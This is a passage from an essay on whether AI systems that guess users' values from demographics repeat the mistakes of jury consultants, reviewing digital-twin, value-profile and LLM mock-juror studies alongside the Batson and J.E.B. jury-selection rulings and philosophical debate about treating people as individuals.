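| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
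| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic and political facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over no personal information, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. It had no significant advantage over the 14 facts, though these included party, ideology and religious attendance. Toubia and colleagues had earlier reported that the same kind of twin was 88 percent as accurate as people's own retests, but their test had no demographic comparison.

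The correlations improved more. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues use the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only demographics might answer 3 for both, which is one point off each time. The twins might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but correctly shows who feels less in control. That helps a researcher who wants to rank people, but does little for someone who wants advice that fits. Even the better correlation, 0.197, is weak. It accounts for about 4 percent of the variance (0.197 squared), the same share that group membership explains in the 60–40 example.

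The twins also stayed close to their demographic stereotypes. On average, their answers differed by 13 percent of the scale from those of twins built from demographics alone, and by 25 percent from those of the real people. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which announced the study's publication in *Science Advances*, describes the twins as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual one. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not solve the problem.

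Park and colleagues may have found a much larger gain because their interviews covered some of the same subjects as the survey, although they had chosen an existing script to avoid tailoring it to the test. Peng and colleagues point out that the transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews revealed about the survey answers. The twins, by contrast, had to predict answers on subjects such as privacy and political donations from data such as personality scores and answers to logic problems. Park and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they removed answers from the same category as the question, the advantage of survey data over demographics fell to five normalized points.

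Peng and colleagues also object to the correlations in the interview study, which compare one person's answers across many questions. If nearly everyone considers theft worse than divorce, a model that predicts the average answers for everyone will have a high correlation for each person, even though its predictions don't distinguish between people.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found a result between these two. The study predicted the 2023 answers of 500 people in a Dutch household panel, using what they had said before. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of the answers with no personal information, 50.7 percent with 34 background facts, and 53.1 percent with a summary of past answers plus the most relevant ones. Past answers added about as much as background facts did, and neither added much. The same information improved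 the predicted spread of answers in the population far more. The distance from the real spread fell from 0.530 with no personal information to 0.375 with background facts and 0.306 with past answers.

### Describing values in words

A value profile summarizes a person's record in a few readable lines, which loses some information. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) measured that loss. A language model wrote a value profile from examples of one person's ratings, and a second model used the profile to predict that person's other ratings. The profiles kept at least 70 percent of the useful information in the examples and contained more of it than demographics such as age and race did. Grouping people by their profiles also explained more of the disagreement in ratings than the most predictive demographic groups did.

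Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested whether a profile changes the advice a chatbot gives. They wrote 1,501 dilemmas in which two values pull in different directions. Such conflicts are common: in a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained one. Before answering, their system works out which of the user's 19 values matter most for the question:

s_v = u_v × r_v

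Here u_v is the user's score for value v compared with her own average, and r_v is the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose the Texan whose daughter wants a loan scores 1.1 on caring for people close to her, 0.9 on independence, 0.4 on tradition and −0.3 on security. If tradition is half relevant to the loan and the others are fully relevant, the results are 1.1, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3. The chatbot would emphasize care and independence and play down security. A guess from her age and religion might have led it to emphasize caution instead.

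The researchers had a second model rate the values each answer expressed, then compared the resulting ranking with the user's own. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order.

| What the model knew | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.133 |
| All 19 value scores | 0.292 |
| Only the values selected for the question | 0.372 |
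| The selected values, plus training to express them | 0.522 |

Demographics did almost nothing to improve the predictions, and a few relevant values improved them more than the complete profile did. Hwang and colleagues likewise got better predictions from the eight most relevant answers than from all of them.

This test favors value profiles because it scores the answers against the same questionnaire that produced the profiles. It shows that a model can use a user's stated priority, but not that the priority predicts what the user will choose. Human readers also noticed less of a change than the table suggests. On a six-point scale, they rated the selected values at 4.62 in personalized answers (without the extra training) and 4.44 in ordinary ones.

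### What people buy and watch

Some companies have plenty of data on what their customers do but little on what they think. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn shopping histories and film reviews into descriptions of people and to estimate each person's demographics. The researchers then used 30 descriptions at a time to simulate a group, such as people aged 30 to 49, and compared the simulated answers with the group's real ones in five surveys.

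Descriptions based on shopping histories were more accurate than a single demographic fact, such as "You are male", in only one of the five surveys. On the General Social Survey, the distance from the real answers was 0.163 with shopping histories, 0.169 with film reviews and 0.151 with the single fact. These descriptions did poorly partly because the model often put people in the wrong group, and accuracy improved substantially when the researchers supplied people's real demographics. Descriptions based on answers to the same survey worked best, and they improved with more answers.

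Lee and colleagues scored only groups, so their study can't show whether a person's purchases predict that same person's opinions. Observed choices can be very informative when they are closely related to the question. For example, the railroad juror went back to heavy lifting soon after back surgery, which was probably much more informative to the lawyer than his grocery receipts would have been.

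### Who and what stay hard to predict

Jia and colleagues found that their simulations failed most often on questions that divided people, offered many possible answers or depended on personal experience. Answers about family and religion were easier to predict than answers about leisure, personality and social life. People with unusual combinations of answers were also harder to predict. The union organizer in the choir is therefore hard to predict even for a system that has asked her about herself, although a group-based guess about her is also especially likely to be wrong.

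These failures are partly predictable. Jia and colleagues trained a second program to judge whether a simulated answer would match the real one. Using only the form of the question and the person's background, it was right 68.5 percent of the time. Assuming that every simulated answer was correct would have been right about 53 percent of the time. A developer could use such a program to decide when a chatbot should ask the user instead of guessing.

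Peng and colleagues' twins did relatively poorly on politics and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. They also tended to give the correct answer, where there was one, even when their human counterparts did not. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that users who put achievement, status or power first were the hardest to serve. The researchers suspect that these priorities conflict with the cautious, helpful manner that chatbots learn in training.

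Some studies found larger errors for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith 2026), a Pew Research Center test of digital twins, reported especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Jia and colleagues found little difference by gender, age or household type, but their Dutch comparison did not cover education, party or race, so the findings are compatible. Smith's companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Interviews may make accuracy fairer across groups. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups with interviews than with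 demographics.

### A group as a starting point

Someone who knows a person's group and one of her answers can combine them. Suppose 70 percent of older churchgoing Texans support a law that restricts strikes by public employees. Before the Texan has said anything, the odds that she supports it are 7 to 3. The chatbot asks whether employers usually treat workers fairly, and she says no. In her group, 40 percent of the law's opponents would say no, but only 10 percent of its supporters, so this answer is four times likelier from an opponent. The rule for updating is

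new odds = old odds × P(answer | supporter) / P(answer | opponent)

which turns 7 to 3 into 7 to 12. The chance that she supports the law is now 7 / 19, or about 37 percent. Counting people gives the same result. Among 100 members of the group, 7 of the 70 supporters would say no, and so would 12 of the 30 opponents.

One answer has reversed the guess. Any answer more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times likelier to come from an opponent than from a supporter would do so, while one only 1.5 times likelier would leave the chance of support at 61 percent. If the chatbot had ignored her group and started from even odds, her answer would have put the chance at 20 percent, and the guess would have been the same. A second, equally informative answer would lower the chance to 13 percent if the chatbot used her group and 6 percent if it didn't. But if she only repeats herself in other words, counting the answer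 twice makes the chatbot overconfident.

A similar calculation works for habits. Suppose members of a group choose the cautious option 70 percent of the time on average, and a user has chosen it c times in n decisions. A reasonable estimate of her own rate is

(0.7k + c) / (k + n)

where k is the number of decisions that the group average is worth. If individual rates typically differ from the average by about 19 points, k is 5. A user who was cautious once in five decisions gets an estimate of 45 percent, halfway between her group's rate and her own. If she was cautious 10 times in 50, the estimate is 25 percent, and her group hardly matters. The more the members of a group differ, the smaller k is and the sooner her own record takes over.

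Group attributes are most useful for a new user, or for a question unrelated to anything the user has said. In Hwang and colleagues' study, demographics and ideology added four points when the model knew nothing else, but only two when it had eight relevant answers. Jury researchers found that adding demographics to jurors' attitudes did not improve predictions. A developer therefore has good reason to leave out group attributes once the user has answered the question itself or a close one.

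The formulas reduce the group's influence as evidence about the person accumulates, but a language model may not, so leaving the group in the prompt is risky. The digital twins had hundreds of answers from each person, yet their responses were still closer to those of the demographic versions than to the person's own. Developers can check for this by comparing predictions with and without the group label for users whose answers they already know.

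### The costs of asking

Few people would spend two hours in an interview to get better advice about a loan, or even fill in the 57 items of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's questionnaire. But the first few facts seem to provide much of the benefit. In Hwang and colleagues' test, three relevant answers worked nearly as well as eight, and a fifth of an interview gave most of the accuracy of a full one. Asking the Texan what she hopes the loan will achieve would take a few seconds and might help more than a long personality test.

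Detailed records also create risks for the people they describe. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that a simulated person should belong to the individual it portrays, like genetic data. His team restricts access to the simulations and logs how researchers use them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that systems should collect value profiles only with informed consent that the user can withdraw. They warn that advice matched to someone's values is probably more persuasive to that person, so a seller or political campaign could use the profile to manipulate them. Data collected without asking people carries risks too. Lee and colleagues used anonymized shopping records but did not release the descriptions they made from them, in case someone could identify the shoppers.

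People don't always answer honestly either. *Data-Grounded Empathy* (2025), a paper on interviews about working life, describes social desirability bias, the tendency to give socially acceptable answers, and says a human interviewer may strengthen it. People may also lie strategically. Joan Little's defense team relied on background facts partly because prospective jurors might hide that they had already made up their minds. A chatbot's user usually has less reason to lie, but someone who has already decided to lend money may describe herself as generous so that the chatbot will agree with her decision.

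Even honest answers may change. Participants in the interview study changed nearly a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person but seems to be enough to get a sense of someone's attitudes.

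Some values take shape only during the conversation. The Texan may never have considered whether she cares more about her daughter's independence or her own savings. If the chatbot first asks whether she could afford to lose the money, she may start to think of herself as cautious, and a profile based on her reply would partly reflect the question. Starting with an open question, such as what worries her and what she hopes for, would influence her less. If her answer changes after she hears the arguments, the chatbot can't tell whether she has learned something about herself or has simply been persuaded, so it should ask her which answer to use.

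## Do AI systems repeat the jury consultants' mistakes?

AI systems repeat some of the consultants' mistakes, and in one experiment a model misjudged many of the same people. Murthy and colleagues had three consultants and a random forest predict the verdicts of 137 mock jurors. The consultants' majority vote was wrong for 42 jurors and the random forest was wrong for 25. The random forest was right about 21 of the 42 jurors the consultants misjudged, so both were wrong about the other 21. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on only about eight jurors. The 21 jurors' questionnaire answers probably pointed to the wrong verdict, so a better way of combining the answers might not have helped much.

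The random forest was trained on hundreds of known verdicts in the same case. A language model usually has only a description of the juror and its general training, so it is more like a consultant who works from general experience.

### Language models as mock jurors

Some lawyers already rehearse trials in front of simulated jurors. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) tested how closely such jurors match real people. About 1,200 Americans eligible for jury service read one of four versions of a robbery case. In every version, George and William were on trial together, and George had confessed to committing the crime with someone else. The versions differed in how clearly the confession pointed to William. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find William guilty. They then gave each participant's sex, ethnicity, party,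 income and education to three language models and asked for that person's rating.

| Prediction | Average size of error | Average error, counting direction |
|---|---|---|
| The human average for everyone | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell treat the 2.03 points in the first row as the normal amount of disagreement between people. Guessing the human average for every juror would give the same error, so all three models did worse than a guess that ignores the profile. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

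In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment on a sexual assault case, using three language models instead of people. The models put the probability of guilt at 64 percent on average, compared with 59 percent for people, but voted to convict only 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people. Both groups were harsher on white defendants and on defendants who faced several allegations. The models also rated guilt as more likely when the accuser had reported the assault sooner, which made little difference to people. A lawyer who used the models to decide which facts to stress would have correctly judged that the number of allegations mattered, but would have overestimated the effect of a delay in reporting.

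Commercial products have done no better in the one independent comparison that the law firm Holland & Hart describes. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025) had several AI mock jurors predict the outcomes of two cases. The predictions differed widely from human decisions and from one another, and even the same product gave inconsistent predictions. UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) describes a mock trial in which three chatbots acquitted a Black teenager of robbery, although the judge in the real case had found him guilty. The mock trial was a demonstration, and a single disagreement can't show whether the chatbots or the judge was mistaken.

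### Leaning on visible traits

Jury consultants and AI systems have both relied too much on group membership to predict a person's values, though consultants say they now rely more on attitudes. Prompting a model with a person's demographics repeats the consultants' older method, and it often fails to improve predictions about individuals.

The models' reading of the confession was a bigger problem than stereotyping. If stereotypes had caused most of the error, the models' ratings should have been too high for some groups and too low for others, but each model's average error varied by less than a point between the four largest ethnic groups. Harrington and Stillwell argue that the models assumed that a juror's identity dictated their answers. When the confession named William, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 to all 46 Black jurors, all 33 jurors whose education ended with high school, and everyone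 in two of the five income brackets. But these groups overlap and together cover much of the sample for that version of the case, so a simpler explanation is that the model gave 9 to nearly everyone, whatever their profile.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) reports stronger signs that models rely on traits. In the study, 20 models made more than 400,000 decisions as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher toward defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own and more lenient toward those who resembled them. A juror's ideology also strongly affected how serious a crime the model chose. Wu considers this similar to what researchers have found in human juries. But no people judged these cases, and GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants and the jurors. It designed some defendants to fit stereotypes that would win sympathy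 from people of a certain ideology, so a model could produce the pattern just by recognizing the stereotype. Real jurors are less predictable, since they can be harsher on a defendant who resembles them when guilt is clear.

### Reusing a profile in a new case

Lawyers made the mistake of applying the same rules to different cases more than consultants did. Darrow applied his rules about Lutherans and Baptists to almost any defendant, while the consultants in Joan Little's trial paid for a new survey because they expected each case to be different. A language model that has no data on how people react to a particular case has to rely on associations from other texts.

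In Harrington and Stillwell's results, the size of Claude's error varied widely even within one case. Claude's ratings averaged about half a point below people's in the two versions where the confession pointed most clearly to William. In the two vaguer versions, they were about 4.4 points too low, with people rating the confessions at about 6 and Claude at about 2. Anyone who had checked the model only on the clearer versions would have thought it fairly accurate on average. Adding 2.34 points to every Claude rating would remove the overall bias, but the ratings would then be too high for the clearer versions and still too low for the vaguer ones.

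The researchers later trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on the human answers, and its ratings came much closer to the real ones. They trained it on average or most common answers and tested it on the same scenarios. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a survey, but it doesn't show that the model could predict reactions to a new case.

### Confidence

The evidence that consultants and AI systems are overconfident is mostly indirect. Little's team expected its model to be highly accurate but could not check. A direct test would compare a predictor's confidence with how often it was right. Murthy and colleagues did not run this test on their models, and their consultants named a side without saying how sure they were.

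Simulated respondents' answers vary too little, which is one sign of overconfidence. A model that gives almost everyone in a group the same answer is in effect predicting each member's answer with near certainty.

Explanations can make a weak prediction look better founded than it is. In six ratings, all of them 2, Claude justified doubts about the confession by citing the juror's education, with phrases such as "as someone with higher education". But in those versions of the case, Claude's average was just under 2 at every level of education, so the juror's schooling can't have been the reason. Similarly, the prosecutor in Rodney Smith's trial said she had removed D. M. for being a teacher of a certain age, after keeping a man who also taught.

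### Questions that confirm a guess

Asking people about themselves helps only if the questions can show that a guess was wrong. In *Hypothesis Testing in Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire* (2014), Crocker Otis, Greathouse and colleagues had attorneys and law students write questions to test a guess about a prospective juror's attitudes. They then gave the participants possible answers, asked what they would conclude, and compared those conclusions with the ones given by Bayes's theorem, the rule the chatbot used to update its odds on the Texan's view of strikes. The attorneys' choice of questions biased their conclusions, and in some cases so did the guess itself. The attorneys also gave the juror's answers too much weight.

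Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a juror supports the death penalty, and asks whether some crimes deserve the harshest punishment. If 90 percent of supporters and 60 percent of opponents would say yes, a yes raises the chance of support only to 60 percent. A lawyer who concludes from that answer that the juror supports the death penalty will be wrong 40 percent of the time. If he instead asked a question to which 80 percent of supporters and 20 percent of opponents would say yes, a yes would raise the chance to 80 percent.

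The study shows this error in lawyers and law students, but consultants may write better questions. It also assumed that jurors' answers were given in advance, while in court a juror may pick up on what the lawyer expects. In *Jury Selection & Voir Dire*, Kovera describes her laboratory's further experiments on whether jurors' answers come to match those expectations.

A chatbot could make the same mistake by asking the Texan whether she would worry if her daughter gave up a steady paycheck. Almost any parent would say yes, including one who would gladly lend the money. Researchers could test for this by repeating the lawyers' experiment with a chatbot. They would give it a guess about a user, let it choose the questions, and compare its conclusions with those Bayes's theorem gives. Peng and colleagues' digital twins seem to have the opposite fault. They stayed close to demographic stereotypes,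 so they gave people's own answers too little weight. But the twins didn't choose the questions, so this result doesn't show whether chatbots ask leading ones.

### Wrong guesses that nobody sees

Lawyers and consultants rarely learn about their mistakes, but AI developers can look for theirs. Harrington and Stillwell compared three models' predictions with the answers of about 1,200 people, more than most consultants could check in years. They found that one model's predicted answers were much more skeptical of the evidence than people's real answers.

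In ordinary use, though, a chatbot may get no more feedback than a lawyer does. If it wrongly assumes that the Texan values caution, she may take its advice anyway or close the window. If she gives it a thumbs-up, she liked the answer, but the assumption may still be wrong. Ahn and colleagues' review found that most researchers could also check predictions person by person, but don't.

Firms that sell predictions have less reason to publish their failures. Heise and Heise think jury consultants' research for private clients raises fewer concerns about integrity than other social science does. But because this research is meant to influence trials, they don't want it to escape scrutiny, especially when it consists of mock juries and surveys.

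Sellers of simulated jurors have published some comparisons with human jurors, but these can rest on very little evidence. *The Future of Litigation Research* (Reeves and Yeykelis, 2026) describes a contest between a human mock jury and software from Viewpoints.ai, the company Yeykelis runs. In the invented case, a woman was hurt on a bar's mechanical bull and again when a drunk customer hit the vehicle she was riding in. The human jury sided with the defense by 7 to 4 and would have awarded a little over $50,000 if it had been forced to. The software simulated 100 jurors and drew 10,000 juries from them. The most common result was 7 to 5 for the defense, with an award of $200,000. Reeves and Yeykelis called the contest a tie.

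The awards differed by a factor of about four, and the match between the votes means little. Twelve coin flips would split 7–5 for the defense 19 percent of the time, and 23 percent of the simulated juries split that way. The human result is also uncertain. If the 11 jurors voted independently, a 7–4 split is compatible with anywhere from about 31 to 89 percent of similar people favoring the defense. Reeves and Yeykelis agree that more tests are necessary, but they also argue that successful simulations in marketing, education and other fields support using AI in litigation. They are applying results from one setting to another, as lawyers did with their juror profiles.

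Heise and Heise propose dealing with transparency through contracts, which would also suit simulated jurors. A law firm could require the seller to disclose how often its predictions matched individual people, what the majority baseline was, and how the software performed on cases it had not seen.

### Software that profiles real jurors

Other products collect information about the actual people in the jury pool. ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors who might be on their side* described several in 2023. Vijilent searched social media and public records for signs of bias, and Momus Analytics scored and ranked jurors. Momus said it did not use age, country of origin, race, religion or sex. Its scores may still reflect these traits, because other data, such as a person's neighborhood, can stand in for them. The article gives no accuracy figures for any of the products. Richard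 Gabriel, a trial consultant, told ABA Journal that AI was wonderful for gathering data but he doubted its ratings of people. He said a job title might suggest that a juror has led others, but it doesn't reveal the personality that makes someone a leader.

Jurypicks, a startup described in the same article, looked for statistical patterns in surveys about a wrongful-termination case. The study that compared consultants with a random forest also used a wrongful-termination case, and its lead author has the same name as Jurypicks' founder, Ashwin Murthy. If they are the same person, that study is far better evidence than most sellers offer, although it tested general methods and not a product.

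Lawyers in every jurisdiction may currently look into jurors' social media, according to panelists cited in an American Bar Association article. They may find a fact about the individual, such as a post about the defendant, or only evidence that the juror belongs to a group. Draikiwicz, in *Googling, Profiling, and Drafting a “Fantasy Team” of Jurors*, gives the example of a defense lawyer in a capital case who notices that a juror often posts about her Catholicism. The lawyer may keep her because the Catholic Church opposes the death penalty. Although the juror wrote the posts herself, the lawyer is still guessing her view of the death penalty from her religion. Draikiwicz considers online searches a continuation of what private investigators and consultants have long done. One app, now defunct, let lawyers take a virtual tour past a juror's house and purportedly predicted votes.

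The Viewpoints.ai software also breaks down the simulated votes by age, gender, education and race, and Reeves and Yeykelis suggest that lawyers could use the results during jury selection. A lawyer who did so would be striking real people because of how a language model had answered for imaginary ones. The Supreme Court has also forbidden striking jurors because of their race or sex.

### Jurors and users

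The record of jury selection can't be applied directly to chatbots, because a verdict is harder to predict than an opinion. Jurors vote after hearing evidence that may change their minds. Kovera reports two trial simulations in which a certain kind of questioning during voir dire made people more likely to think a juvenile defendant was guilty, but the difference disappeared once they had heard the evidence. A consultant can therefore be right about a juror's attitude and wrong about the vote. Demographic prompting does poorly on surveys even though no trial comes between a person's attitude and their answer.

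A lawyer also needs much less accuracy than an assistant does. Suppose half of a jury pool is hostile, and 60 percent of the people a lawyer strikes are in fact hostile. Ten strikes remove six hostile jurors on average, and the replacements include five, so the jury ends up with one fewer hostile juror, which can decide a close case. It doesn't matter to her client that the other four people she struck would have been on his side. An assistant that guesses values correctly for 60 percent of its users gives the other 40 percent advice meant for someone else, though it is supposed to help them too.

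The assistant can make up for this by asking the user questions. Lawyers often can't do the same with jurors, because many courts have shortened voir dire or left the questions to the judge, according to a review on the law site Jotwell. A user can also correct a wrong assumption in her next message, which a struck juror can't do.

On the other hand, one model's mistake can affect far more people. If a million users belong to a group that splits 60–40 on some question, a chatbot that always attributes the majority view to all of them is wrong about the same 400,000 people every time they ask. A person whom one consultant misjudges might do better with the next, but this difference is smaller than it sounds, because Murthy and colleagues' three consultants agreed with one another far more often than chance would explain (a kappa of 0.76). Models also differ in their mistakes. Claude's ratings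 of the confession were too low on average and Gemini's too high, and averaging all three models' ratings would have reduced the overall bias to about half a point.

An error that a chatbot repeats is also easier to find and fix than the separate hunches of thousands of trial lawyers. A developer who discovers that a chatbot wrongly treats older churchgoers as cautious about money can correct this for all of them at once, then check the correction against what such people say about themselves.

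## Is it wrong to judge people by their groups even when the guess is accurate?

Making a chatbot's guesses about older churchgoers more accurate may not make them acceptable. American law forbids lawyers to act on some guesses about jurors, no matter how often those guesses are right. Philosophers have several explanations of what could be wrong with an accurate guess, and these lead to different rules for a chatbot that infers a user's politics from her religion.

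### Race and sex in the jury box

James Batson, a Black man, was tried in Kentucky for burglary and receiving stolen goods. The prosecutor used his peremptory challenges to remove all four Black people in the jury pool. When the defense objected, the judge said the lawyers could "strike anybody they want to", and an all-white jury convicted Batson. Under *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), he could have contested the strikes only by showing that prosecutors removed Black jurors in case after case, which was nearly impossible where courts kept no record of jurors' race. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court let defendants contest strikes based on what the prosecutor did in their own trials.

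Justice Lewis Powell's opinion set out the procedure that Rodney Smith's lawyer later used. The prosecutor's reason for a strike need not justify removing the juror for cause, but it can't be a belief or intuition that Black jurors will favor a Black defendant. Powell wrote that fitness to serve depends on a person's own qualifications and ability to consider evidence impartially. In his view, striking a juror because of race harms the defendant, the excluded juror and the public's trust in the courts.

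Powell did not ask how often the prosecutor's belief is right. It may be right slightly more often than chance, since Lehmann and Smith found that Black jurors rated the same evidence as slightly more favorable to the defense than other jurors did. The rule forbids lawyers to act on that difference, whatever its size. The justices still disagree over such cases and split 5 to 4 on one from Mississippi, according to The Charlotte Post's *Supreme Court ruling a win for colorblind jury selection* (2026).

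In *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994), six of the nine justices extended the rule to sex. Alabama was suing a man for child support on a mother's behalf. The state removed men from the jury, and the man's lawyer used all but one of his challenges to remove women. The resulting all-female jury found that the man was the father.

The state argued that men might sympathize with the alleged father and women with the mother. Justice Harry Blackmun replied that Alabama had offered almost no evidence that sex predicts jurors' attitudes, and that most studies had found no such effect. But he added in a footnote that classifications based on impermissible stereotypes are unconstitutional "even when some statistical support can be conjured up for the generalization". He objected that striking jurors by sex signals to everyone in the courtroom that some people are presumed unfit because of their sex, and repeats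 the assumptions that had long kept women off juries altogether.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor voted with the majority but was more open about the ruling's drawbacks. She believed that a juror's sex sometimes matters, and cited research in which women were somewhat more likely than men to convict in rape cases. She wrote that the ruling made any such correlation irrelevant as a matter of constitutional law.

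Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, considered Blackmun's discussion of accuracy irrelevant, because the majority would have forbidden these strikes even if sex were a remarkably good predictor. He mainly argued that neither sex was worse off, since lawyers may strike members of any group and each side in this trial had struck the sex it distrusted. Chief Justice William Rehnquist added in his own dissent that men and women differ in experience as well as biology, and that expecting this to affect their outlook is not merely stereotyping.

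Scalia's argument works for men and women as groups, but it does little for a man sent home because he is a man. He gains nothing when the other lawyer sends a woman home because she is a woman. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Court had already recognized that jurors have a right not to be excluded because of their race, even when the defendant is of another race. If the right belongs to each juror, excluding the woman wrongs her too and does not make up for excluding the man.

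These rulings apply to removing jurors in a public court, so they don't bind a private company whose chatbot guesses people's values from their race or sex. The courts' reasoning applies to the company only as a moral argument, if at all.

### Why lawyers may still strike teachers and talkers

The Court did not forbid most other guesses. Blackmun suggested that lawyers could strike everyone with military experience, which would remove mostly men, or every nurse, which would remove mostly women, as long as the reason was not a pretext. *The Propriety of Peremptory Challenges for Perceived Personality Traits* (Girvan, Cramer and colleagues, 2013) lists other reasons that federal courts have accepted, including a juror's age, disability, occupation, lack of an occupation, slovenly appearance, support for legalizing marijuana and tendency to exaggerate. Federal appeals courts have barred strikes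 for religious affiliation, but one allowed a prosecutor to remove a devout Christian who seemed forgiving and likely to hesitate to judge anyone.

A lawyer's stated reason for striking a juror doesn't have to be a good one. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Supreme Court let stand a strike that the prosecutor had explained by the juror's long hair and beard. A lawyer may therefore act on an unsupported hunch about beards, but not on a documented difference between men and women. The law protects groups with a history of exclusion, largely regardless of how accurate the guess is.

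Girvan and colleagues defend this arrangement with a new example. They showed 314 psychology students a video of an expert testifying about how dangerous a convicted murderer would be. Outgoing students were less inclined to favor the death penalty when the expert seemed unsure of himself, while his confidence made little difference to introverts. The researchers imagine a defense lawyer who expects the prosecution's expert to be very confident and so removes the three most talkative people in the pool. The experiment only weakly supports this strategy, because students responded to a highly confident expert much as they did to a moderately confident one.

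Girvan and colleagues' argument about fairness doesn't depend on the experiment. If a talkative person loses a seat, someone else gains the experience of serving, so society loses nothing unless the exclusions fall repeatedly on the same groups. Extraverts have never been barred from juries as a class, so striking them is unlikely to damage confidence in the courts. The peremptory challenge is also much older than any right to serve. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended it as protection for a prisoner who takes a dislike to someone's "bare looks and gestures". Girvan and colleagues would limit it only as much as needed to protect disadvantaged groups. They concede that a trait such as conscientiousness, on which racial groups' average scores differ modestly, would be a harder case.

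This explains the law well but gives the talkative juror no reason to think she was treated fairly. She and D. M. both lost their seats because of how people like them tend to react, though only D. M.'s removal had a history behind it that made it an insult.

The American Society of Trial Consultants defends peremptory challenges on practical grounds. Its *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (2022) argues that judges seldom remove jurors for cause and tend to believe those who confidently promise to be fair, although confidence doesn't predict fairness. The society therefore expects that many biased jurors would stay without peremptory challenges. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Salerno and colleagues, in which fewer than 2 percent of respondents could name a bias of their own. Neither demographics nor the brief questions typical of federal courts predicted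 respondents' judgments, but 11 of 13 more detailed questions did.

The society's members earn their living from jury selection, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their evidence supports better questioning more directly than it supports unexplained strikes. Arizona abolished peremptory challenges in 2022, but the consultants prefer the approach of Washington and California, which made racial strikes easier to contest. Washington's rule also treats certain reasons for a strike as presumptively invalid, such as distrust of the police or living in a high-crime neighborhood, because lawyers had often used them to remove jurors from minority groups.

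### Treating the Texan as an individual

Suppose 80 percent of the people at the Texan's church vote Republican, and she tells a chatbot about her church choir, then asks it to explain a bill that would restrict strikes by public employees. The chatbot concludes that she is a Republican, opens with the case for the bill and leaves out the unions' best argument.

One natural complaint is that the chatbot failed to treat her as an individual. Benjamin Eidelson defined this idea precisely in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). In his view, we can generalize about people and still treat them as individuals. Treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life, when that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. It also requires that any judgment about her choices not disparage her capacity to make them for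 herself.

If the Texan has already mentioned her years as a union organizer, a chatbot that still answers from her religion fails the first requirement. The case is less clear if it has been told only about the choir. Joining a church is partly her own choice, so the chatbot has used some evidence of how she shaped her life, but it could get better evidence by asking her. A lawyer with an hour for a whole panel can plausibly say that such evidence is out of reach, but a chatbot talking with one person usually can't. A reply that begins "as a conservative" fails the second requirement because it treats an 80 percent estimate as certain and leaves no room for her to have decided otherwise.

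Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objected in *"We Are All Different"* (2011) that supposedly individual evidence is statistical too. Her union career suggests that she will oppose the bill only because people with such careers usually would. Treating her as an individual could then only mean using all the relevant information the chatbot can reasonably get, including her religion. A chatbot that ignored her religion would be treating her less as an individual.

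This objection defeats the idea that group evidence and individual evidence differ in kind, but they still differ in degree, and here the difference is large. Far more can go wrong in inferring her view of the bill from her choir membership than from her statement that she opposes it. Lippert-Rasmussen's position also requires the chatbot to keep looking after it has found one informative label, so it does not justify relying on her choir membership alone.

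Erin Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) considers several readings of the complaint in its title and rejects it as a general theory of what makes stereotyping wrong. Everyday cases make such a theory hard to defend. A pharmacist who warns every customer over 65 about a drug's side effects ignores their differences but wrongs nobody. If the chatbot had used the choir only to guess that the Texan might like hymns, few people would object. Its answer about the bill was objectionable largely because it used the guess to withhold an argument from someone who had asked for an explanation.

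### How much evidence is enough

Other philosophers think that the moral stakes change how much evidence a belief needs, a view called moral encroachment. A simple rule for actions illustrates the idea. If acting on a correct guess does good worth b and acting on a wrong one does harm worth c, then acting does more good than harm on average only if the probability of being right is above

t = c / (b + c)

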